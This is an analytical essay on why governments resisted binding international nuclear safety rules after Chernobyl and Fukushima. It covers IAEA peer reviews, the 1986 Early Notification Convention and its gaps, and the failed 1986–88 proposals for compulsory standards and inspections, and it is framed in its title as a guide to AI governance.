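# Failed pushes for binding nuclear safety rules after Chernobyl and Fukushima, and what they predict for AI

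## How nuclear safety is overseen, and what a binding rule would add

Each country is responsible under its own law for nuclear safety, which means preventing accidents at its nuclear plants and limiting the harm from those that happen. After the accidents at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, some governments asked for international safety standards that every state with reactors would have to meet, and for outside inspectors whom no state could turn away. Both times, governments as a group agreed on something weaker. That record bears on how governments would respond to a serious AI accident.

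### The two accidents

On 26 April 1986, power surged in reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, during a safety test. Explosions and fire threw fragments of uranium fuel into the air. Two men died in the explosion, 134 emergency workers developed acute radiation sickness, and 28 of those workers died within the year, according to UN agency figures in Svetat na Zdraveto's *Какви са последиците за здравето 40 години след Чернобил?*, a Bulgarian survey of the evidence. The World Health Organization and the Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimate that the accident exposed about 8.4 million people to radiation and that more than 350,000 had to move permanently, according to El Diario NY's *40 años del accidente de Chernobyl* (2026). Later deaths are harder to count. In 2005, a UN-backed panel of more than 100 scientists attributed about 50 deaths to the accident so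 far and projected that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people, according to Teleamazonas' *Secuelas de Chernóbil de 1986* (2026). Between 1991 and 2015, doctors in the contaminated regions recorded over 19,000 thyroid cancers among people who had been under 18 when it happened, and the UN's scientific committee on radiation attributes about a quarter of them to the accident.

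For ten days, wind and rain carried radioactive iodine, caesium and strontium from Chernobyl in the Soviet Union across Eastern and Western Europe. *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991), an audit by the US General Accounting Office for the Senate, reports that the West German government paid its farmers more than $100 million for lost crops, while Austria paid nearly $70 million and Hungary and the United Kingdom about $10 million each. Austria had no nuclear power plant in operation, and its regulators had no right to inspect the reactor that failed.

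On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast. The running reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down as designed, but a tsunami about 14 metres high came over the sea defences and flooded the backup generators. Without power for cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three of the reactor buildings. About 160,000 people left their homes. In 2021 the UN's scientific committee reported no health damage among Fukushima residents that it could attribute directly to radiation, and Japan's government has acknowledged one worker's death from lung cancer as radiation-related. The evacuation did far more harm, and Fukushima prefecture counts over 2,300 deaths from causes such as exhaustion and interrupted medical care. Very little of the damage fell outside Japan, which makes Fukushima a weaker case than Chernobyl for the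 argument that the safety of one country's reactors concerns every country.

### Operators, regulators and the IAEA

The company or agency that holds a plant's operating licence has prime responsibility for the plant's safety, as IAEA officials Franz-Nikolaus Flakus and Larry Johnson explained in the IAEA Bulletin (1998). A national regulator grants the licence and enforces it under national law. No international body can license a power reactor or order one to close.

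The IAEA's powers come from its Statute, the treaty that founded it in 1957. Article III.A.6 allows the Agency to set safety standards, which it applies to its own operations and to projects that use materials, equipment or information it has supplied. It applies them to a state's other atomic energy activities only if that state asks. Article III.D requires the Agency to respect "the sovereign rights of States".

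The Agency has real authority over the projects it assists. The IAEA has explained that a state receiving reactor assistance must sign an agreement to follow the safety standards. Article XII of the Statute, printed in East Germany's Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), also entitles the Agency to examine a reactor's design and check it against health and safety standards. States accept these conditions because they want the help. Article III.A.6 also allows the Agency to apply its standards wherever the parties to a treaty request it, so governments that wanted compulsory standards after 1986 needed other governments to sign a treaty but did not need to rewrite the Statute.

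The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) describe three tiers of safety standards. Safety Fundamentals state the basic objective and principles. Safety Requirements, phrased with "shall", set out what states and operators have to do to protect people and the environment. Safety Guides, phrased with "should", recommend ways of doing it. Despite the "shall", a requirement binds a state only if that state has written it into its own law or agreed to it in some other way. When the IAEA surveyed 30 member states with nuclear programmes in 1983, nine had officially endorsed the standards or used them as a regulatory requirement, according to GAO. Nineteen used them as background for national rules or for training, and two did not use them at all. The survey predates Chernobyl and Fukushima, but each state still decides whether the standards bind it.

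### How a review mission works

The IAEA also sends teams of foreign experts to assess how states and plants perform against the standards. These peer reviews produce advice but carry no penalties. Two kinds of mission matter most here.

The IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022) describe how an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) visits a power plant. The operator requests the mission 18 to 24 months ahead, through its regulator or another government body, and names the plant. According to the IAEA's *Preparing for an OSART mission*, the host side must also commit to paying, though eligible countries can draw on an IAEA fund. About a year before the visit, the team leader spends three days at the plant settling the scope. The plant's staff then assess themselves against the standards and send the team the results.

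The team consists of two IAEA leaders and up to 16 outside reviewers, none from the host country. For about two and a half weeks, they watch people work, read records and interview staff, giving priority to watching people work. Each afternoon they go over the day's facts with their counterparts at the plant, and a member of the plant's staff may sit in on the team's daily meeting. They write up each weakness as a recommendation (the plant "should" do something) or a suggestion (it "should consider" it). The IAEA describes the review as "neither a regulatory inspection, nor an audit".

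The host comments on the draft report before the IAEA sends the final version to the host's government. For 90 days only the IAEA, the host organisation and the regulator may see it. The IAEA then lifts the restriction unless the host state asks it not to. A smaller team returns 12 to 18 months after the first visit and grades progress on each point as resolved, satisfactory or insufficient. If a plant has made insufficient progress on, for example, more than half of ten or more points, the strongest measure in the procedure is for the team to recommend that the state invite it back in a year.

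An IRRS (Integrated Regulatory Review Service) mission does the same for a national regulator. The IAEA reviews the laws behind the regulator, its independence, and how it licenses, inspects and enforces. The state applies two to three years ahead and assesses itself before a team led by a senior regulator from another country arrives. The team's findings tend to concern organisation more than hardware. For example, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*, a team that reviewed the IAEA's own radiation-safety regulation told the Agency to develop an inspection programme and arrange independent assessments of the regulator's safety culture. A follow-up comes within two to four years. The IAEA considers a full review every ten years good practice, but each state decides whether to request one.

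There is decent evidence that plants act on the advice. The IAEA says operators have resolved or made satisfactory progress on more than 95% of OSART findings by the time of the follow-up, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. But the figure is the Agency's own, and it covers only plants whose owners wanted a visit. Plants that never invite a team are the harder problem. According to GAO, by September 1991 OSART teams had reviewed 61 of the world's 412 operating power reactors, about 15%, and none of the 16 Chernobyl-type reactors then running. An official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told GAO that countries could offer their "best" reactors for review or not request a review at all.

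Some of this improved without any new obligation. GAO complained that teams had made only 11 follow-up visits by 1991; the IAEA (2021) counted 152 by October 2021. The IAEA also reports that states asked for missions more often after Fukushima. But the host still decides whether to invite a team, which plant it sees, whether the public can read the report and whether to act on it. A binding rule could take away some or all of these choices, and the disputes after each accident were largely about which ones it should take away.

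### Safeguards: inspection as a treaty duty

The same Agency already runs inspections that most states cannot refuse. These inspections are part of its safeguards system, which checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use into weapons. Governments declare what material they hold and where. IAEA inspectors then visit, count and measure it, take samples, and install seals and cameras. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states submit only the facilities they choose, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. If the Agency finds a breach, its Board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

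This difference comes from a separate treaty, not the IAEA's Statute. Under the Statute, the Agency applies both safeguards (Article III.A.5) and safety standards to a state's own activities at that state's request. In the treaty, states promised each other to request safeguards, which made them compulsory. States have made no equivalent promise for safety.

OSART teams look for hazards and incompetence, such as worn equipment, poor training and procedures that staff ignore, while safeguards inspectors look for deliberate diversion of nuclear material by governments that have every reason to hide it. An operator could account for every gram of a reactor's fuel and still run a dangerously careless control room, and safeguards inspectors would not pick that up. The difference also explains why states might think inspection by invitation is good enough for safety. An inspection that a government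 can schedule or decline would be useless for catching it cheating, whereas an operator presumably wants to know about its own faults. That is only partly true, because finding a fault can mean an expensive repair, a shutdown or public embarrassment, which gives owners of the worst plants reasons to avoid a visit.

### Four levels of obligation

A binding rule is an obligation in a treaty or law that a state must meet, unlike a recommendation or a political declaration. Because such a rule can require very little or a great deal, the word "binding" is too loose to classify what governments asked for and what they got. Four levels of obligation cover the nuclear cases, on an analytical scale that no treaty uses.

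1. To notify an accident. Radiation escapes from a plant near a border, and the government must promptly tell its neighbours what happened, where and when. States accepted this duty in 1986, after the Soviet government had been slow to tell anyone about Chernobyl.
2. To report on one's safety to other states. Every few years a government writes an account of its laws, its regulator and its plants, and other governments question it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 works this way.
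3. To admit outside reviewers. A foreign team arrives at a plant and the host may not refuse it. Safeguards inspectors have this right. OSART teams do not.
4. To meet a set standard. Every reactor must have, for example, an emergency cooling system for its core and a structure to contain escaping radioactive material.

The example at the fourth level was a real issue in 1991. GAO reported that the oldest Soviet-designed pressurised-water reactors, the V230 model, had neither feature. A government bound by such a rule would have had to upgrade its old plants to newer requirements (backfitting) or close them. In 1990 the chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, the industry's own safety body, suggested that holding the older Soviet designs to Western standards would mean shutting them at once. Several of the countries that ran them had few other sources of power. A duty to meet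 a standard can therefore deprive a country of much of its electricity, whereas a duty to notify requires almost nothing of a government until an accident happens.

The scale runs roughly from least to most demanding for a state, but a higher level doesn't necessarily include the lower ones. A state could bind itself to a standard and let nobody in to check, or admit reviewers who have no standard to hold it to. A general promise to run plants safely, even in a treaty, falls short of the fourth level because nobody could use it to show that a particular plant fails to comply.

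The word "review" is ambiguous at the second and third levels. It can mean that officials from other countries meet to read what a government has written about its own plants, or that engineers from other countries walk through those plants. Diplomats call both peer review, so a government can truthfully say that its nuclear safety undergoes international peer review even if no foreign reviewer has ever been inside one of its reactors. Each attempt after 1986 has two positions on the scale, the level its sponsors wanted and the level governments accepted. Where a text promises "review", its position depends on which kind of review it provides for.

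## The 1986 Early Notification Convention

Before Chernobyl, governments had declined to make cooperation after a nuclear accident compulsory. From 1981 to 1984, the United States tried to persuade other countries to negotiate a worldwide treaty on emergency response. According to a 1988 GAO briefing for Congress, many of them thought it would intrude on matters within their own jurisdiction, such as the regulation of nuclear safety. They accepted voluntary IAEA guidelines instead, published in 1984 on emergency assistance and in 1985 on which accidents to report and what information to share.

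The Soviet government officially told the IAEA about Chernobyl two days after the explosion, when radioactive material had already spread over much of Europe. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led the Soviet investigation, blamed the delay on a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to realise that contamination would cross the border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents*. Accounts differ on how well Soviet officials knew the guidelines. The newspaper reported that they had helped draft the 1984 guidelines, while an IAEA official told GAO that they had taken no active part in drafting either set.

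### Four months of negotiation

Australia began pressing for new treaties in early May, and West Germany called for special sessions of the IAEA's governing bodies. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power. On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to convene government experts to draft two agreements, one on reporting accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them.

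The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. They worked from drafts that the IAEA's staff had prepared. The Agency's General Conference adopted both treaties without a vote on 26 September, and 50 countries signed them that day. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident took effect on 27 October. It needed the consent of only three states, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway had given theirs by signing without waiting to ratify.

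GAO attributed the change of mind to the size of the accident and the Soviet failure to follow the guidelines. The treaty's modest demands must also have helped, and the Brazilian and American experts noted with approval that it would create no new financial burden. Governments with nuclear programmes also had reason to want a treaty that might reassure the public. Italy's expert said his government would find it difficult to go on developing nuclear power without public support, and Indonesia's hoped the treaties would restore confidence in nuclear energy. Some governments proposed compulsory safety standards at the September session, which would have cost operators far more, but the conference did not adopt them.

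The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations and 31 countries with operating nuclear power plants. Kyrgyzstan became a party in October 2025.

### What a state must do

The Convention covers accidents at any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including reactors on warships, and at any plant that makes or reprocesses nuclear fuel or manages radioactive waste. It also covers the transport and storage of fuel and waste, the use of radioactive isotopes in medicine, industry, farming and research, and the use of isotopes to power spacecraft. It applies to both military and civilian reactors and fuel plants.

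An accident at one of these facilities does not by itself create a duty to tell anyone. Article 1, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), sets two conditions:

1. Radioactive material escapes, or is likely to.
2. The release has crossed or may cross an international border, and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

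Once both conditions hold, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that the release has physically affected or may affect. The first notice gives the nature and time of the accident and, "where appropriate", its exact location. The Convention sets no deadline in hours.

The state must promptly follow up with what it knows about the cause and likely course of the accident, and about the quantity, composition and height of the release. It must also report weather and water conditions, measurements of radioactivity in the environment, and the steps it is taking to protect people outside the plant. Neighbouring governments need this to work out where the cloud will go and whether, for example, to keep cattle indoors. The state must update the information and, as far as is reasonably practicable, answer questions from affected countries. It may mark what it sends as confidential.

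The IAEA's main job is to relay this information to the other parties, its own members and any other country at risk. Every party must keep a contact point open around the clock. The Convention does not empower the IAEA to investigate a suspected accident or to demand an explanation from a government that stays silent. Parties can take disputes about the Convention to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins, as Uzbekistan did in 2025.

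An earlier draft of the convention required countries that detected contamination to report their measurements to the IAEA, which would pass them on. The drafters dropped that article because information from two sources about one accident might overlap. The omission troubled Argentina's expert in 1986. The US expert preferred a single line of responsibility, arguing that the state where the accident happened would know most about it. The system therefore depends on that state to report the accident.

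### Nuclear weapons

The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons or releases from weapons tests. Whether to include them was the hardest dispute of the four weeks in Vienna. Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran and Japan jointly proposed covering any nuclear accident that could matter to another country, without mentioning weapons. Iran also submitted a version that explicitly mentioned weapons. Iran's expert said the same two countries opposed both versions. He did not name them, but the US expert acknowledged that until the day before the final meeting he had been instructed to oppose any inclusion of weapons activities, explicit or implied, for national security reasons.

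The Americans also argued that weapons accidents posed too small a hazard to the public to need detailed rules. India's expert replied that if the precautions were as foolproof as the nuclear-weapon states claimed, they would have virtually nothing to report and so no reason to object. He also dismissed the security argument, arguing that the proposal asked only for immediate notice of an accident so that other countries could protect their people. But even a bare notice tells other governments that a weapon was at a certain place, and Article 5 would have required much more. A narrower duty to report only the time, place and radiation levels of weapons accidents would have met most of the American concern.

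The chairman, Dutch ambassador van Gorkom, found a compromise on the last day. Under Article 3, states "may notify" other states of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. Spain had threatened to stay out of the treaty unless it covered everything, and Iran had threatened to block agreement, but both gave way. At the September conference, the five nuclear-weapon states each pledged to disclose any weapons accident likely to affect a neighbouring country. Japan's expert hoped that governments would treat Article 3 as a legal obligation, but "may" does not create one. France's expert had already said that a state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that endangered its national security.

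### Who decides that an accident matters

The second gap, which affects civilian accidents, is that the Convention doesn't define "radiological safety significance". The government that had the accident decides, at least at first, whether the release is large enough to matter and whether it could reach another country. Switzerland's expert pointed out that European governments had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, and he expected the same to happen with this phrase.

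This is serious because, before its duty to notify begins, a government must make the same judgement that Shcherbina said Soviet officials had got wrong. A government that is mistaken, or pretends to be, can stay silent and argue that it had nothing to report. France and Italy told GAO's investigators or their sources that they questioned whether the wording would allow a repeat of the Chernobyl delay.

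The US State Department replied that a numerical threshold would slow reporting. Officials would have to calculate the dose abroad almost instantly, from poor data, before they knew whether the rule applied. Governments would also have to agree in advance on how to model the way a release spreads and how it reaches people, which the Department thought impracticable. It concluded that a definition could discourage "forthright and timely reporting".

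This is a persuasive argument against a numerical trigger. But in August, Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a trigger that needed no calculation, under which a state would have had to notify whenever a release led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. Soviet authorities began to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the Chernobyl plant, on 27 April, the day before they told the IAEA, so this rule would have required them to give notice at least a day earlier. Some experts opposed the proposal because, they said, the Board had asked only for a treaty on accidents with effects across borders. Italy's expert rejected that reading and refused to join the consensus on Article 1, though Italy signed the convention in September.

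The Dutch delegation tried again at the September conference and asked states to voluntarily report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant. The conference referred the idea to the Board for later discussion. "This was the common denominator that was achievable today," Blix, the IAEA's director general, told reporters.

The European Community went further among its own members. During its negotiations, officials told GAO that its arrangement could cover accidents the Convention left out, including some at military facilities, and that there were no plans for a similar agreement with the Eastern bloc. Decision 87/600/Euratom, which the Community's Council adopted in December 1987, requires a member state to notify the European Commission and the members at risk when it decides on widespread measures to protect its public in a radiological emergency. The drafters in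 Vienna had rejected a similar trigger. Governments could evidently write a clearer rule, but they did so in a smaller group that already shared institutions and law, and the rule didn't bind the Soviet Union.

### The Assistance Convention

The companion treaty, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, took effect on 26 February 1987. It lets a country ask other states or the IAEA for experts and equipment in an emergency. Each state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. The country that asked directs the work on its territory, normally reimburses helpers that want repayment, and protects them from arrest and lawsuits unless it has opted out of that provision.

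GAO reports that about four days after the Chernobyl explosion, with no such system in place, Soviet citizens on the IAEA's staff unofficially approached American colleagues about buying large quantities of a plastic film that would hold radioactive dust to the ground. The Americans gave them the name and address of a US company. The treaty offers a proper channel for such requests. Its critics objected to how it divided costs. Luxembourg's expert thought it unacceptable that a state that had caused an accident could charge its victims for helping them clean up.

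### Fukushima, ruthenium and Ukraine

The 2011 Fukushima accident was the first disaster on the scale of Chernobyl after the Convention took effect. It was televised worldwide, so there was no silence like the one after Chernobyl, but governments still complained. Lysenko, an official of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, wrote in *Is the Nuclear Renaissance Over?* (2011) that many participants at an IAEA conference that June said information from Japan and the Agency had been incomplete and late.

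An AFP report, *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*, said IAEA experts had found that Japan never implemented "the convention" on nuclear emergencies. AFP described a convention on cooperation between the IAEA and states that may need help, which fits the Assistance Convention better than the Early Notification Convention. The finding therefore probably doesn't show a breach of the duty to notify. The complaints about Fukushima mostly concerned the quality of information after everyone knew of the accident. The Early Notification Convention is weak there because it requires a state to pass on data only "as then available" to it.

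The ruthenium cloud of 2017 was a harder test because no government admitted to an accident. In early October, IAEA member states told the Agency they were detecting ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that does not occur naturally. Thirty-six countries sent measurements at the IAEA's request, according to Safecast, a volunteer radiation-monitoring group. French and German authorities traced the probable source to the southern Urals, where Russia operates the Mayak nuclear complex. On 20 November, Russia's weather service reported that a station near Mayak had measured 986 times the usual background level of the isotope, according to AFP's *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). Rosatom denied that Mayak was the source and pointed to high readings in Slovakia and Romania, some 3,000 km away. In December, a senior Mayak official came close to conceding that the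 isotope could have come from his plant, according to Bellona (2017), an environmental group.

Lithuania's energy minister, Žygimantas Vaičiūnas, said that his government had sent the IAEA a note calling for compliance with the 1986 Convention, according to the Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania sends note to IAEA over radioactive leak in Russia*. Lithuania had a strong complaint but a weak legal case. The release crossed several borders, and if it came from Mayak, it came from the kind of facility that the Convention covers. But Nuclear Engineering International reported that the IAEA judged the concentrations in Europe to be far below the level at which people would need protection. Russia could therefore argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for other countries. The 986-fold reading is weak evidence against that argument, because the usual level of ruthenium-106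 in the air is close to zero.

An international commission of scientists later examined the evidence without reaching a joint conclusion. In July 2018 ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, stood by its own analysis of where the release had started, while four European members of the commission were still waiting for a Russian institute to answer their technical questions. The IAEA's network gathered readings from dozens of countries but could not make anyone admit responsibility for the release.

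The war in Ukraine has raised a problem that the drafters barely considered. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, and the Convention puts the duty to report an accident on the state whose facility it is or which has jurisdiction or control over the operator. Ukraine and Russia are both parties, and each could dispute the other's right to speak for the plant, although the US expert had praised the 1986 text for leaving no doubt about who must report. It is also unsettled whether damage from an attack counts as an "accident", although Australia's expert said in 1986 that the word covered sabotage and terrorism. Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety have recalled both 1986 treaties in discussing the war, according to the yearbook entry *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, and some have revised their emergency plans.

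It is unclear whether any government has ever formally invoked the Convention to report its own accident. Lithuania's note clearly appealed to the Convention, but Lithuania was not the country reporting an accident. Governments can also report through the IAEA's ordinary incident system without citing a treaty, as they did with their ruthenium readings, so the absence of a formal notice would not prove that an accident went unreported.

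The most specific proposal to tighten the duty after Fukushima came from Russia. As Lysenko described it, a state would have to notify the IAEA and all interested parties within a very short fixed period, and there would be an immediate preliminary rating of the accident's severity on the international scale. A fixed period would have given "forthwith" a definite meaning. Unless the parties also rewrote Article 1, though, the period would start only after a government had decided that its accident mattered abroad. In 2017 Russia's position was that there had been no accident, so the period would not have started.

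The parties have never amended the Convention. With its current membership, 67 states would have to request a conference to amend it, and 88 would have to vote for the amendment. The amendment would bind only the states that accepted it.

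## The 1986–1988 proposal for compulsory standards and inspections

The two treaties that governments signed at the special session of the IAEA's General Conference, in Vienna from 24 to 26 September 1986, apply only once something has gone wrong. At the same session, Austria's foreign minister, Jankowitsch, called for rules to prevent accidents. He proposed that the Agency draw up "binding safety standards for existing and future nuclear plants" and that its specialists verify compliance, according to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987). (The minutes report speeches in the third person, so the exact words may be the note-taker's.) He was asking for the third and fourth levels of obligation together, meaning reviewers whom a state could not refuse and a standard for them to apply.

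Jankowitsch modelled his proposal on safeguards. He said the Agency had earned a high reputation by monitoring nuclear material, and that extending this work to plant safety would be a "gigantic step" towards preventing another Chernobyl. He believed the Statute already permitted this, and it did, provided the states concerned agreed to a treaty. But he needed the support of governments with reactors, and Austria was badly placed to persuade them. Its voters had rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, and Jankowitsch told the session that better safety would serve for a transition, after which all countries might give up nuclear power. Governments that planned to run reactors for decades had reason to wonder what standards Austria wanted.

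### Who else wanted binding rules

West Germany made a similar request for the opposite reason. Its delegate, Wallmann, called nuclear power a trump card for mankind and wanted to restore public confidence in it. He proposed that governments update the Agency's safety recommendations and make them mandatory, and that all states declare themselves willing to have OSART teams inspect their plants regularly. West Germany had already offered its own plants for inspection.

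The West German plan would have differed from the Austrian one by using the OSART method of inspection, though without requiring an invitation. One weakness was that a government can withdraw a declaration of willingness more easily than it can leave a treaty. Another was that OSART teams looked at how staff ran a plant, not at its design or construction. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the session that the Agency had never reviewed the design of a nuclear power plant, so it would have had to learn how before it could verify standards of the kind Austria wanted.

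Ireland had proposed an international safety inspectorate even before Chernobyl. One of its main jobs would have been to check national regulators, according to the IAEA's *Provisional Record of the Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1987). Ireland also wanted regional agreements under which a country worried by a neighbour's radioactive release could demand a prompt OSART-style inspection. Finland's delegate was more tentative. He said it would be easier to convince the public that reactors were safe if it were possible to develop international standards and expand the means of verifying compliance, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting* (1987).

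Several other governments asked for binding standards but said less about who would check them. The Dutch, who had drawn on the IAEA's standards for their own codes, wanted the Agency to make it a priority to examine how those standards could be made more binding. Chile thought the two new treaties would remain inadequate unless countries committed to respecting minimum international standards. Italy's delegate said that a state could not hand over its responsibility for safety, but that every country should now commit to adopting standards at least as strict as the international ones, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1987).

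The Soviet position was closer to these than one might expect. Shcherbina listed the parts of the international regime that Gorbachev had proposed in May, including an agreement that countries building or operating nuclear plants would follow the Agency's technical recommendations. In his speech he also called for safety analyses of existing plants, but he did not say who would carry them out or mention foreign inspectors. Read generously, this was an offer to accept a standard without outside inspection.

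### Blix on aircraft, ships and reactors

Blix told the session that there were relatively few binding commitments on nuclear safety, while air and sea safety had long had binding international rules. He found this unsurprising because aircraft share airspace and ships share sea lanes, which made common rules obviously essential, while a reactor stays on one state's territory. He said governments had cooperated on reactor safety because each gained from the others' experience, and had acted out of common concern only for plants near borders.

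Chernobyl weakened that reasoning by showing that a distant reactor could contaminate a country's milk, so in practice governments did share an airspace with each other's reactors. Blix reported that others had concluded the rules should be the same everywhere and that international authorities should verify that states applied them. His own recommendation was milder. He said that reactors differ by type and site and that making the existing standards binding would not be easy, but that governments should seriously consider whether they could work out "some basic mandatory rules or criteria".

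His comparison explains why governments should want common rules better than it explains how they could get them. A country that distrusts a foreign airline can close its airspace to it, so an airline that wants to land abroad has a reason to comply. Chernobyl gave governments a stake in each other's plants but no similar leverage. Austria could not keep out the fallout, and the Soviet Union lost nothing by ignoring Austrian opinions about its reactors.

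### The countries with most of the reactors

The United States did not mention binding standards in its speech. Its delegate, Herrington, read a message from President Reagan saying that each country was responsible for the safety of its own nuclear programme. Herrington then asked for more cooperation, more research and further Soviet answers about the accident. He said the session was needed only because one country had failed to meet its international responsibilities. He argued that no system of regulation would work if a plant employed badly trained people or followed careless procedures.

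France objected on principle. Its delegate, Madelin, argued that moving the power to regulate to the international level would cause a loss of responsibility incompatible with the greatest possible safety. This is a serious worry, because when two bodies watch the same plant, each may assume that the other has caught a problem, and a regulator can use an international certificate to excuse its own failures. Madelin added that the Chernobyl accident had come from a particular technology and should not call other designs into question. Spain agreed that the state alone should adopt international recommendations and supervise how plants applied them.

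Britain's delegate ruled out an international inspectorate, or even a European one, because reactors were too diverse, inspectors would face language problems, and they needed to be permanently close to the plants they inspected. He proposed instead that the Agency organise peer reviews of national regulatory systems and learn to judge the quality of inspectorates, which is roughly what IRRS missions do now. Ireland welcomed the suggestion, though it had asked for something stronger.

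India and Japan took no position on compulsory standards or inspection. India's delegate, Ramanna, attributed Chernobyl to a chain of human errors, thought reactor safety was well under control, and wanted the Agency to study inherently safer designs. Japan's delegate said his country had strict domestic inspections and one of the world's lowest rates of plant incidents, but warned that a small oversight could still lead to a disaster.

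West Germany supported the proposal despite having a large nuclear programme, so the split was not simply between countries with and without nuclear power. But a treaty without the United States, France and Britain would have left out about half the plants it was meant to cover. According to GAO, the three countries operated 203 of the world's 412 power reactors by mid-1991.

### From the conference to the expert group

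On the last day of the session, the Committee of the Whole drafted a resolution that referred every proposal made that week to the Board of Governors, IAEA documents show, so opponents did not have to defeat the proposal in a vote. Austria's draft and the Soviet programme were on the same list as a ban on attacks on nuclear plants, new rules on compensation and a Dutch call for wider accident reporting. The committee asked the Board to continue the discussion and report back the following year, but did not ask anyone to draft a treaty.

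The Board had already asked the IAEA's staff to convene government experts to consider binding standards, and several delegations placed their hopes in that meeting, due in November. Blix expected the group also to consider revising the non-binding standards, which he thought less difficult. According to GAO's 1988 briefing, the expert working group proposed turning some of the IAEA's standards into minimum binding rules "or guidelines" to which states might commit themselves. This proposal was much weaker than Austria's request because it covered only some of the standards, let each state decide whether to commit itself, and allowed for guidelines where governments would not accept rules.

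Even this went no further at the time. GAO reported that Blix still thought it feasible to turn some standards into general binding minimum rules, but nobody had made a specific proposal.

### The American objections

The United States and many other IAEA members told GAO investigators, or said publicly, that a compulsory regime would infringe national sovereignty, cost too much, be impractical and have doubtful benefits. The United States also wanted to avoid a "tendency towards settling upon the lowest common denominator".

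Sovereignty is a poor reason to think such a regime a bad idea, though it explains why a state may refuse one. States limit their own freedom whenever they sign a treaty, and the United States had just signed two about nuclear accidents. Fallout also interferes with a neighbour's control of its own territory, without the neighbour's consent. Switzerland's delegate said that his country respected national sovereignty but that sovereignty should not impede essential cooperation. The French argument about diluted responsibility is harder to answer. It is strongest against an international body that licenses or runs inspections in place of the national regulator, and weaker against a minimum rule that each national regulator enforces and outsiders occasionally check, which is close to what Italy wanted.

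The cost objection was partly right. The Agency had little spare money, and Iran's delegate complained that before Chernobyl officials had proposed cutting one part of the Agency's safety budget by up to 25%. Developing countries feared that new safety work would take money from technical aid, and the nuclear-weapon states feared the same for safeguards. OSART teams usually reviewed six or seven reactors a year, according to GAO's 1991 audit. At that pace, reviewing each of the world's 412 reactors once would take over sixty years. Visiting each reactor every ten years would have meant about 41 visits a year. With 15 experts spending three weeks on each visit, this would have taken roughly 40 working years of expert time annually, which is not much for an industry of that size. Backfitting old plants to meet a binding standard would have cost far more.

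Reactors differed enough to make a single detailed rulebook impractical, as Blix conceded. Drafters could instead require results, such as the ability to contain a release, without prescribing the equipment. But the more general a rule is, the harder it is to prove that a particular plant breaks it, so rules that fitted every reactor might have given inspectors little to enforce.

Compulsory rules alone might not have prevented Chernobyl, because the operators broke rules they already had. They withdrew most of the control rods and switched off important safety systems during the test. A visiting OSART team might have noticed that control room staff treated procedures casually, but OSART reviews did not cover the reactor design that made these violations so dangerous. The American doubt about benefits therefore has some force against compulsory OSART visits alone, but much less against Austria's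 proposal, which included standards for existing plants.

According to the lowest-common-denominator argument, a treaty needs the consent of the countries with the weakest plants, so negotiators lower the standard until those countries can meet it. Operators elsewhere then cite the treaty to challenge their own regulators' stricter rules, and the public mistakes a weak rule for an assurance of safety. The notification treaty, with its vague trigger and its gap for weapons, gave the Americans evidence that negotiators weaken terms to win consent, though the Americans had themselves insisted on the gap.

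The later steps are more doubtful. A minimum standard does not stop a country from exceeding it, and Canada told the session that its standards had gone beyond the IAEA's from the outset. In the 1983 survey, only nine states had endorsed the IAEA's standards or used them as requirements: Argentina, Brazil, Czechoslovakia, Italy, Pakistan, Portugal, Switzerland, Thailand and Turkey. Portugal, Thailand and Turkey had no nuclear power plants. The other six operated only 17 of the 412 reactors running in mid-1991, by which time Italy had none. Almost everywhere, then, the alternative to a low common standard was no common standard.

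The nine countries in the survey do not include Canada or any of the countries with the largest programmes, which wrote their own rules. This suggests that states with their own nuclear industries saw the IAEA's standards as help for newcomers. Governments with that view would resist a duty to follow the standards, whatever the text required. The survey doesn't prove that the remaining countries were less safe.

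### What the IAEA did instead

The IAEA strengthened its voluntary programmes. By 1986 it had 60 codes and guides, covering subjects from site selection to the organisation of government regulators. Expert groups recommended reviewing these standards to add the lessons of Chernobyl, including those on preventing and fighting fires, and the IAEA published updated versions. The updates improved the standards, but states still did not have to adopt them, and GAO found in 1991 that few had.

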